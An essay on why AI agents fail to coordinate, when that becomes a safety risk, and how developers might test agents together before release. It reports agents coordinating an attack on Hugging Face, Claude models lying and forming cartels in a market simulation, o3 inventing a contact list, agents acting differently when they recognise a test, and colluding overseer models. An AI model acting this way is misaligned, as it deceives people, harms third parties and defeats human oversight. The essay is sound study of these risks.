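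A weak reviewer matters more when the review is a safety measure. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for controlling advanced AI involve several systems, such as one model overseeing another. If the overseer misreads the work or approves it too readily, the safeguard fails even if both models did well in solo tests.

The clearest evidence on how harmful failure can be comes from the simulated clinic, where separate agents failed urgent patients more often than a coordinator did. A missed blood test for someone on warfarin could lead to a serious bleed, which a later appointment can't undo.

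Such harm can happen only if someone gives agents control over these decisions. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders.

The premises hold well enough to conclude that the gap becomes a safety problem when a failed exchange can hurt someone before anybody corrects it and the developer has never tested the agent in that kind of exchange.

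### From one failed exchange to large-scale harm

Hammond and colleagues treat miscoordination as the simplest of their three failure modes. They expect it to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, though it may still cause harm in the near term. The other two, conflict and collusion, may get worse as capabilities improve, because the agents pursue goals that lead away from the outcome people want.

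Agents that share a goal and can talk can coordinate easily if one announces what it will do and the others follow. But they first have to recognize that they need to coordinate, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this need isn't always obvious. The two copies of grok-3 in the maze didn't recognize it. Miscoordination may also persist when agents have to act in a split second, or when privacy limits what they can tell each other.

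Miscoordination would cause large-scale harm only if other conditions, such as speed, made it worse. Companies have an incentive to use agents that act faster than people can supervise them, which leaves people less time to step in. In the flash crash of 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

If thousands of agents rely on shared infrastructure, such as a website or code repository, one misleading entry can affect them all, even if they never exchange messages. The danger is greater if the agents run on similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Anderson therefore recommends that any model used to monitor agents differ from the model it monitors, and ideally come from a different family.

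The damage can also continue if nobody can stop the whole system. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when a system's behaviour crosses certain thresholds, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. An exchange can halt trading because all the trades pass through it. When agents from many companies deal with each other directly, each company can switch off its own agent, but the other agents may keep acting on what it has already told them.

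The catastrophic version of this argument is speculative. There is some evidence for each condition separately, but no experiment or incident described here shows an innocent misunderstanding growing into a catastrophe. Hammond and colleagues call the idea that dangerous goals could emerge from large numbers of simple systems speculative, and the current understanding of how this might happen rudimentary at best. They also say they know of no chaotic dynamics in today's most advanced AI systems, although these occur in simpler models of learning agents.

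Anderson goes further and warns of a possible existential risk from harmful behaviour that spreads through a group or appears in many agents at once. Misunderstandings play little part in this scenario. Anderson also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. But Anderson acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed, since the best-known group of rogue agents was only trying to get the answers to a test.

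Miscoordination could therefore plausibly cause serious local harm with today's agents, while the case for a catastrophe from miscoordination alone is weak.

### Will customers punish the failures?

A large part of the gap is probably an ordinary performance problem rather than a safety problem, one that the companies selling agents will have to fix because it will lose them customers. A software company will notice when two coding agents produce a program that doesn't run, and it can go back to using one agent the same day.

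The pressure is weaker when the buyer can't trace the failure or when someone else suffers from it. After the olive oil order, each company had an accurate log and could blame the others. When an urgent patient gets an appointment too late, the patient suffers, but the clinic chose the software.

Hammond and colleagues add that many of these risks are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a solution but no single party gains enough to provide it alone. A developer that trains its agent to state its units also helps its competitors' agents, so it may do less of this training than would be best for everyone.

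Customers may even prefer a less safe arrangement. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were requests for consulting advice based on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted to grow. The other two were software projects, the news system and a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

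Each result received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well the advice followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, it depended on the share of misinformation among the recommended articles or the share of sepsis cases that the system missed. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

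| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

A client who looked only at the business results would choose the Opus 4.1 team every time. Single agents refused the consulting work more often, which earned them a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave the single agents' advice a higher average ethics score (0.72) than the teams' advice (0.38).

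Shen and colleagues think dividing the work caused much of the problem. A single agent saw the whole task and always considered the ethics. In a team, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to the proposal without considering whether it was acceptable.

The ethical gap between teams and single agents doesn't appear with every model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment but stayed the same for news recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4 teams showed a large gap, while OpenAI's models showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. The results show that a team can be more useful to a client and less ethical than a single agent, but not that teams usually are.

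### Why not use one agent?

If separate agents misunderstand each other and drop important constraints, it seems safer to give the whole job to one. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* by having one agent play each role in a team in turn, within a single conversation. The single agent did about as well on coding, mathematics, question-answering and planning tasks as separate agents running the same model.

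The single agent also used less compute, because it could keep its earlier computations instead of rereading the conversation for each role. Suppose a task has four steps that each add 1,000 tokens. Separate agents that each reread everything process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens, while the single agent processes 4,000.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the single agent produces the same conversations as the team with the same probabilities. Tools must always return the same output for the same input, and both arrangements must use the same method (and any shared randomness) to choose their words. The choice of who acts next can depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. The proof also assumes that every role sees the full conversation history.

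Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, with some checks on other small models, so the results may differ for stronger models. A single model can't fully reproduce a team of different models, although it did match one such team in a pilot test. Even so, the objection is convincing when one company owns all the information and runs every agent on the same model. That company should have a specific reason to use several agents, such as a search they can run in parallel.

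Between organisations, however, giving one agent the full history is often impossible. A supplier won't show a retailer's agent the lowest price it would accept, and a patient may not want other patients' agents to see their medical history.

A neutral company could run a coordinator for all the participants, but they would have to trust it with their data and accept its decisions. A mistake by the coordinator could also affect all of them. A single agent therefore works well when someone has the right to pool the information, but many of the exchanges that raise safety concerns happen because nobody has that right.

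### Is poor coordination a useful brake?

The most serious objection is that the gap may protect us. If agents can't order dinner together, they should also find it hard to fix prices or attack a company together. Researchers who help agents collaborate might then make them more dangerous.

Hammond and colleagues give some support to the worry that better collaboration could make collusion easier. Many safety schemes assume that AI systems won't work together against the people who use them. When one model oversees another, for example, the oversight fails if they collude. The ability to agree on terms and confirm that a partner has understood would help two agents collude as much as it would help them schedule a meeting.

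However, unreliable collaboration has already failed to prevent harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had received an alert about suspicious activity in June, but staff decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

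Paliskara and colleagues cite this incident when they argue that miscoordination or misalignment among agents is a safety risk. It was a case of misalignment, because the agents coordinated well enough to succeed at something nobody wanted. The incident therefore shows that a collaboration gap on ordinary tasks can't be relied on to prevent serious harm, but it isn't evidence that such a gap causes serious harm.

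Agents that fail at a simple booking can still succeed in an attack, such as a search for software flaws, where most attempts can fail as long as one agent finds something that works. Poor coordination probably protects least against harmful projects of this kind.

Unreliable collaboration can also weaken the agents that try to prevent harm. In the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. The other agents ignored these emails and then left the objectors out of later ones. When an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it, and the final proposal was less likely to contain a refusal. Better collaboration might have made these teams safer by ensuring that someone dealt with the objection.

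Still, the objection is partly right. Poor coordination may prevent some harmful plans that agents would otherwise carry out, and those cases wouldn't appear in a list of incidents. But developers are likely to reduce the gap for commercial reasons, whether or not safety researchers help them, so it would be risky to rely on it for protection.

### Skills and dispositions

Whether better collaboration makes agents safer depends partly on which skills and dispositions developers improve. Skills such as stating a number's units, asking for a missing fact or checking a proposed answer help with almost any partner. What an agent uses these skills for depends on its dispositions, such as whether it shares what it knows, objects when the group is wrong and leaves other people's work alone.

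An agent can have the skills for joint work without being disposed to help its partners. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-5 mini submitted 95% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, but correctly answered only 45% of its partners' requests, possibly because it hadn't understood that it should help them. Training it to submit tasks more reliably would have done little for the group.

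Making agents more cooperative in general could cause a different problem: they may accept tasks from partners that have no authority to assign them. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents before the attack.

Training agents to resist their partners has risks too. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training them for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that it disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers want agents that can't be exploited and don't exploit others, and Anderson thinks the field is far from knowing how to balance the two.

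Some ways of improving collaboration seem safer than others. If agents state their assumptions in plain language, their partners can correct those assumptions and people can read what the agents agreed. But agents rewarded for using as few words as possible might develop a shorthand that people can't follow.

It would also help if agents treated information from a partner differently from instructions. The supplier's agent should believe the retailer's agent when it explains that a unit is one bottle, but it shouldn't cancel another customer's order just because the retailer's agent tells it to.

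## Which tests before release would catch these failures?

A developer can catch many of these failures before release by testing an agent with partners and adding one difficulty at a time. At least some of the partners should be agents it never worked with in training, because a test with its training partners would miss any private conventions they share. Researchers in robotics and game-playing AI studied the problem of working with unfamiliar partners long before today's language-model agents.

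### Testing with strangers

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all have the same goal, but nobody knows who has a phone or knows first aid, and some don't share a language. The paper challenged other researchers to build agents that could join a group like this without prior coordination, an ability now known as ad hoc teamwork.

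To measure it, they take a team that can do a task, remove one member at random, and run the team once with agent A in the empty place and once with agent B. They repeat this with other tasks and other teams from the same pool. The advantage of A over B is then the average of

s(T + A, d) − s(T + B, d)

where s is the team's score, T is the team with one place empty, and d is the task. Although teams do the work, the result is a rating of one agent, which is what a developer needs before releasing it.

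The rating depends on which teammates are in the pool. Stone and colleagues suggest varying what the teammates can do, how many there are, and how closely the task ties their actions together. They also expected some partners to be old agents that nobody could change. But their procedure uses only teams that already do the task reasonably well, so it isn't designed for partners that lie or stop replying.

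Zero-shot coordination is a stricter version of the problem, in which the agents have no time to learn about each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained with their own copies may each settle on a different 1-point lever, just as they may settle on private ways of numbering a maze. With a stranger, the 0.9-point lever is the best choice because it is the only one that stands out.

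Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. One agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The cross-play score rose to 15.32 when the researchers shuffled the colours differently for each player during training, which made private colour codes much harder to develop.

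Cross-play can still be too easy if the partners are very similar. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues chose an agent that scored 20.99 with partners trained the same way from different random starting points. With 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15. An agent trained with shuffled colours averaged 15.75 with the same people. Some of the drop is probably because the players weren't experts, but that can't explain why the second agent did so much better with them.

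Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 versions of the shuffling method that differed in technical details, and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their training partners. In a game called Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so testing only within a version, which takes less work, would have been enough. But the study covered one game, and all its agents came from the same basic method. Competing AI companies don't agree on how to train their models, so their agents may differ far more.

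Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, applies the idea to groups. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250. Developers can train their agents in each simulated world for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet its other inhabitants until the test. In some scenarios the agents under test are the majority, and in others they are the minority and have to work out the local customs.

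### One delivery, eight tests

A developer of language-model agents could build a similar series of tests around one small job. Suppose a grocer and a pharmacy share a loading bay, and the grocer's agent has to book an hour there for a Thursday morning delivery. The bay is free only at 9 and 11, and the van can come only at 8 or 11, so the agent should book 11.

In the solo test, one agent gets all of this in a single list and makes the booking. If it fails, it probably can't read the calendar or use the booking system, and adding a partner would only make the failure harder to explain.

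Next, the same agent gets the facts in two documents. The bay's calendar lists the hours that are taken, while the carrier's timetable lists the hours when the van is available. An agent that passed the solo test might treat both as lists of available hours and book 8, the only hour on both. Without this test, a developer could mistake that error for a failure to work with others.

In a same-model pair test, one copy of the model has the calendar and the other has the timetable. The copy with the timetable counts from zero and suggests "slot 3", meaning 11 o'clock. The copy with the calendar counts from one, takes "slot 3" to mean 10 o'clock, and replies that the slot is taken. They might conclude that no time works, although either copy could have found the answer alone with both documents.

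Two copies of the agent may also happen to count the same way and succeed without explaining what "slot 3" means. A mixed pair is more likely to expose the ambiguity. The developer should therefore test the agent with other companies' models, including weaker and older ones that are still in use. Each side should open the conversation in half of the runs, because who goes first can affect the result, as it did for o3 and GPT-4.1 mini in the mazes.

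The fifth test is the first in which the partner doesn't try to help. The developer scripts a carrier's agent to cause trouble. It might give the wrong hour, falsely claim that the building manager has approved moving the pharmacy's booking, stop replying, or promise to enter the booking and never do it. A good agent would check the calendar itself, ask the manager, or tell the grocer that it has no confirmed slot. A script is useful because a live model may not make the mistake the developer wants to test.

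In the sixth test, the partner is competent and honest but works for someone else. The pharmacy also needs the slot at 11, for medicines that have to stay cold, while the grocer's flour can wait until Friday. The developer can see whether the grocer's agent gives up the slot, cancels the pharmacy's booking, or exaggerates the urgency of the flour. The agent being tested should represent the pharmacy in half of the runs, because otherwise an agent that always gives up the slot would pass.

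In the next test, sixteen shops share the bay. With two agents, it is usually clear who should act, but in a larger group each agent may leave a problem to the others, as many did when researchers shared a computing budget. If the bay has to close at 10 for repairs, someone has to move the 10 o'clock booking, and perhaps none of the sixteen agents will.

Finally, the sixteen agents use the same calendar for a simulated month. In a short test, every run starts with a clean calendar. Over a month, a wrong entry can mislead agents that had no part in making it, and a temporary rule can stay in the notes after the reason for it has gone. The developer can also replace one of the models halfway through, so that the new one inherits a delivery marked "confirmed" that nobody confirmed with the carrier.

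An agent that fails one of these tests should still take the later ones, because it may do better on them. In the mazes, Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with Grok-3 mini than with a copy of itself.

### Similar tests with language models

Researchers have tried most of these tests with language-model agents, although on different tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on difficult partners. It tests 18 recent models on 240 tasks, many based on real records such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases.

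Each model does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team with a well-behaved scripted teammate, and then in a team with one that causes a problem. Only tasks that the model solves alone count towards its score. The well-behaved teammate is a control, used to check that the model can work in that team. All 18 models scored 20 to 47 percentage points lower when the teammate caused trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, fell from 97.9% to 76.5%.

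The size of the drop depended on the kind of trouble. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted pressure to take an unsafe shortcut in at least 93% of runs. But when they had to divide supplies with a teammate that threatened to walk away, they found the best split for both sides in only 14% of runs, compared with 84% when the teammate was reasonable. The deals they accepted were still worth 95% of the best total on average, so little was lost, but an agent that gives in this easily might also give up a delivery slot that its user badly needs.

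Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model takes over work from a weaker one that has cheated or written a false record. The flagship models handled 81% of these tasks correctly, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. On coding tasks they failed in 56 of 165 runs, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. A test that always starts from a clean state would miss these failures.

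A scripted partner can also be too predictable. In a cooking task in *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent always succeeded with partners that never changed their behaviour. It succeeded 89% of the time with partners that adapted to it and could cook everything it could, but only 33% of the time when the adaptive partners had different abilities. The teammates that Wu and colleagues wrote react to what the model writes but can only choose among prepared lines, so a developer would also need to test with live partners.

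### What to record besides success

An agent can book the right hour in the wrong way, for example by inventing an approval. The developer should therefore record more than whether the booking worked:

| What to record | Question in the delivery test |
|---|---|
| Requests honoured | Did the pharmacy's medicines arrive while they were still cold? |
| Peers overridden | How many bookings did the agent move or cancel without their owners' consent? |
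| Unsupported claims | Did the agent state anything that its records and messages didn't support? |
| Damage to third parties | Did a driver wait for hours, or did another shop lose its delivery? |
| Recovery | How soon after a planted error did the agent notice it, correct it and tell the others? |

To measure damage, Agapiou and colleagues suggest checking whether the other agents' average score falls when the agents under test join them. They also suggest measuring how unequal the others' results are. Paliskara and colleagues measured inequality among users of the shared computing budget with the Jain index:

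J = (Σx)² / (n · Σx²)

Here x is the share of the possible benefit that each of n people received. If four shops each get 75% of what they need, the index is 1. If three get everything and one gets nothing, the average is still 75%, but the index falls to 0.75. An unequal result may sometimes be right, since medicines may deserve priority over flour. Paliskara and colleagues therefore also calculate the index for the best possible plan.

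Recovery tests are more useful when they record separately whether the agent noticed the problem and whether it fixed it. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, 45% of failures (62% among the flagship models) came after the model had recognised the problem. An instruction to check the calendar might help an agent that never opened it, but probably wouldn't help one that saw the error and let it stand.

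An average can hide serious failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71% overall in the same experiments, but it scored 100% for reporting misconduct and 8% for handling conflict. An agent's results can vary just as much between partners. If it succeeds 95% of the time with each of five partners and 40% of the time with a sixth, its average is 86%. The developer should report the agent's result with its worst partner and describe the most harmful individual runs.

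However, the worst result in a large set is partly bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with each of 31 partners. With 50 runs per partner, the lowest of the 31 scores would typically be about 80%. The developer should repeat the runs with the lowest-scoring partner before concluding that the two agents work poorly together.

### How many runs are enough?

If each of the 32 models in the maze experiments opened a conversation with every model, including its own copy, there would be 1,024 combinations. At 50 runs each, a single task would require 51,200 dialogues. Davidson and colleagues avoided running that many by testing only selected mixed pairs.

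Fifty runs are also too few to rule out a rare failure. If an agent fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough runs to make this chance at most 5% when p is 0.01:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

About 300 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, the developer needs about 470 runs in total, with no other failures. After 50 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

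The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. The flagship models never failed to report misconduct in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but each model had at most 90 runs, so its true failure rate could still be about 3%. The rate could be somewhat higher because each task appears three times, which means the runs aren't fully independent.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs still. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time, and the developer wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 85%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, each version needs

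n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680 runs

A drop to 80% would be much easier to detect, with about 200 runs per version.

A developer with one new model only has to test the pairs that include it. If the new model is one of the 32, that means one same-model pair and 31 mixed pairs in both orders, or 63 combinations. Using a panel of six reference partners reduces this to 13.

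| Plan for one task | Combinations | Runs of each | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 models with one another | 1,024 | 50 | 51,200 |
| All 32 models with one another | 1,024 | 300 | 307,200 |
| One model with all 32 | 63 | 300 | 18,900 |
| One model with its copy and a panel of six | 13 | 300 | 3,900 |

The cost of a run varies widely. Wu and colleagues paid between $1.80 and $662 per model for a full set of tests at list prices, not counting the partners and judges. Their conversations last only three to eight rounds. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through the 74 scenarios in their benchmark, MAMUBench, takes about 3.4 billion tokens with a peer team of Claude Opus 5 agents, or about 46 million per scenario. Their usual 20 runs of each scenario would take about 68 billion tokens, and 300 runs would take about a trillion.

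Long tests with many agents are probably the closest to real use, but they are also the most expensive to repeat. In the survival game ALEM, Tessera and colleagues ran open-weight models 20 times at each difficulty level but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 10 times, because of the cost. A developer could use the whole panel of partners in short tests, then run the month-long test with only the two that caused the most trouble.

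### Choosing a panel

A useful panel for the delivery test might contain a strong model from another company, a small distilled model, an older model still in wide use, an open-weight model, and two scripted partners with different faults. One model can also play several characters. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5 mini played agreeable, extraverted and neurotic partners, intended to be cooperative, assertive and cautious respectively. This costs little, but characters run on the same model may share blind spots.

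Any panel can miss a bad combination. If the new agent fails badly with 3 of the other 31 models, a random panel of six would include none of those three about half the time. Choosing the panel carefully should help if similar models cause similar problems, but the maze results suggest that it is hard to predict how a pair will perform.

Developers could also train agents for a fixed panel. An agent could learn the habits of six known partners without getting better at working with unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues keep 80 of their 240 tasks private for a similar reason, and so far the models have scored about the same on the private tasks as on the public ones. A developer could keep some partners out of training and replace part of the panel with each release.

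### What tests before release can't show

No panel can include future models. If a carrier switches to a newly released model a week after the test, the results no longer apply, and the developer may not know about the change.

Automated judges add a second uncertainty. A program can check whether the bay is booked for 11, but deciding whether the pharmacy agreed to move usually takes a person or another language model. Suppose a judge catches every override but also flags 2% of harmless runs. An agent that overrides someone in 1% of runs will appear to do so in about 3%. More runs can't then show that the true rate is below 1% unless people review the flagged cases.

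Wu and colleagues compared their judges' labels with people's on 40 messages and found 82.5% agreement. With so few messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The judges matter less in these tests than they might elsewhere, because code checks the final result and the judges' labels only determine which prepared line the scripted teammate uses next. A wrong label can still make the test easier or harder for a model.

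An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Wu and colleagues decided not to give their benchmark to people partly because a person would know that the conflict wasn't real and could work out how to get the best score. A language model might do the same. If an agent leaves other shops' bookings alone only when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Realistic names, messages and calendars make a test harder to recognise, but an agent could still recognise it.

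Simple tests can also overestimate how well an agent will do at work. An agent that notices a double booking in an otherwise empty inbox might miss it on a busy day. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues placed models in offices where something needed doing but nobody had asked them to do it. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models acted in 92% of runs on quiet days, but in 72% on busy days, when they had their own work and routine messages kept arriving.

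### Staged release and monitoring

Since some failures will get past the tests, the developer can release the agent gradually. It might first serve a few buildings, with a person approving every change to someone else's booking, and then take on more buildings if nothing goes wrong. The early users bring partners and situations that the developer didn't think of.

Limited releases also provide far more runs than a developer could afford to simulate. Suppose the agent makes a harmful booking once in 1,000 attempts. In 300 test runs, the chance of seeing even one is only 26%. A limited release of 100 bookings a day would produce 3,000 in a month, which raises the chance to 95% while causing only about three harmful bookings on average. A full release with 10,000 bookings a day would cause about ten every day.

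The developer learns from those failures only if someone recognises them. The records should therefore include logs like those that would have explained the olive oil delivery and, if possible, show which model each partner was using. The developer could then notice that failures began when a carrier changed its model, and stop automatic bookings with that carrier.

Small changes take a long time to confirm. If the agent makes 20 bookings a day with one carrier, it needs 34 days to reach the 680 bookings that the earlier calculation requires. For serious events, such as a cancelled delivery of medicine, the developer should investigate the first case rather than wait for a statistical result.

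Gradual release also puts the people in the first few buildings at risk, so it suits bookings that are easy to reverse much better than decisions that could injure a patient. A release to a few buildings can't show what will happen when thousands of agents ask for the same slots.

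## Who is responsible for testing agents together?

Companies have to divide responsibility for these tests, because no single company has the information to run them all. Suppose the grocer's and the pharmacy's agents run on models from two developers, and the building's owner runs the calendar for the loading bay. The developer of the grocer's model can test it with many partners before release, but doesn't know that the grocer will later tell its agent never to accept Friday deliveries. The grocer can test that instruction but can't see the pharmacy's instructions. The building's owner sees every booking, so it may notice that the two agents keep moving each other's slots, but it can't tell whether they misunderstood each other or are doing what their users asked.

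Each of them can still do part of the job:

| | Can test | Can disclose | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model with copies of itself and with other developers' models | Joint scores, known weaknesses, changes between versions | The release, or a customer's access |
| Deployer, such as the grocer | Its own agent, with its real instructions and tools, against simulated partners | What its agent may agree to, and who answers for it | Its own agent |
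| Platform owner | All the participants' agents in a copy of the calendar | Patterns across all bookings | Any booking or agent on the platform |

A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't stop other people from running their copies. If the two agents arrange a swap by email, nobody listed in the table sees the whole exchange.

The most workable division of responsibility gives each test to whoever has the information to run it and can act on the result. Model developers would test their models with unfamiliar partners and publish the scores, deployers would test their own instructions, and platform owners would test the participants' agents together. Governments would have to step in when the harm falls on outsiders or when there is no platform owner.

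### Within one company and between several

Reid and colleagues point out that when one company governs every agent, it can apply every control itself. It can assemble the agents in a test environment, start with a few agents and a short list of permitted actions, and add more as it gains confidence. It can also delay a reply, garble a message or remove an agent to see whether the others recover. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the human reviewers too. The company can insert known errors into the queue of actions awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers catch at their normal pace.

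Many agents are never deployed. Risk assessors usually want a list of everything a system might do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent, so they refuse approval or restrict the agent to narrow tasks. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company might instead treat an agent like an apprentice and judge it on evidence that builds up over time. But a company can't hold an agent accountable as it could an apprentice, so a person would still have to answer for the agent's work.

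When several companies share a system, each company controls its own agent, their agreement sets common duties, and whoever runs the shared infrastructure enforces the technical rules. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000.

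The buyer could have caught this before release by changing the limit during a test. The marketplace could have prevented it by giving buyers time to cancel. The seller was much less able to catch or prevent it because it couldn't see the buyer's limit.

The companies can also test their agents together. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement could require this, with the platform supplying the test environment and sharing the results. Without such an arrangement, a company can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own. The results then depend on how well the company guessed what the other agents are like.

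Companies have little reason to look for some failures, such as price-fixing that raises their profits. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared agreement must require checks for collusion. Even that may not be enough if the marketplace takes a percentage of each sale, because it also gains from high prices.

A platform owner's power to stop agents mattered in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025 and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A person eventually ended the search, and the organisers later banned o3 after months of similar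 inventions.

The organisers could do this because they ran the platform. On the open internet, nobody can remove another company's agent. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator could halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business while trying.

### What developers test now

Developers publish some tests with several agents, but these mainly measure how much a team can do for one user. According to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a search task in which it directed other Opus agents or agents running the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while the best single agent scored 83.73%.

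That is a gain of 2.8 percentage points, but it is weak evidence of how agents would perform together at the loading bay. The agents in a search team share one goal and one developer, and an orchestrator can discard a bad result. The grocer's agent has to deal with an agent that another developer built and that serves a different user.

Vending Bench Arena, one of the two exceptions Anderson found in published system cards, puts models from different developers in the same market. That can expose lying and price-fixing, but it is less useful for testing whether two agents can share information and complete a job together.

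The ability to work with other agents has meanwhile become a selling point. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to coordinate more than 1,000 agents at once. The model can also delegate simpler tasks to smaller models.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before its release. Developers have therefore accepted early testing by outsiders. A joint test would also need a model from another developer, but testers can pay to use one that is already on the market.

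It is less clear that a bad joint result would delay a release. Developers usually tie their strictest release decisions to a few severe dangers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, these include chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and catastrophic harm from misalignment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers similar dangers, along with harmful manipulation and models that undermine human control.

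None of these frameworks sets a limit on how badly an agent may work with others, so an agent that often misreads its partners' messages wouldn't cross any of their thresholds for that reason alone. A joint test could still matter under the frameworks if, for example, it showed that a group of agents could carry out a cyberattack that one agent couldn't. A developer can also delay a release for reasons outside its framework.

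Anthropic published its experiments with groups of agents as research, so it is unclear whether they influenced any release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have similar private results, but a company choosing between two models can't use them to compare the two.

### What rules and official bodies ask for

The closest thing to a rule is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

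Developers that sign the code agree to consider miscoordination, conflict and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of serious risk. They also agree to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will use. A developer that advertises a model as able to coordinate 1,000 agents would struggle to argue that solo tests meet this standard.

However, the code doesn't specifically require a test with another developer's agent, and the developer largely decides which risks to examine closely. It also applies to large-scale harm, so a double-booked loading bay would fall well below its threshold. The duties fall on the model's developer, although the grocer may have written the instruction that caused the problem.

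The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It covers security, identity and the ability of agents from different companies to work together. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The standards could help the grocer's agent confirm that it is talking to the pharmacy's agent, but not that both agents use "slot 3" for the same thing.

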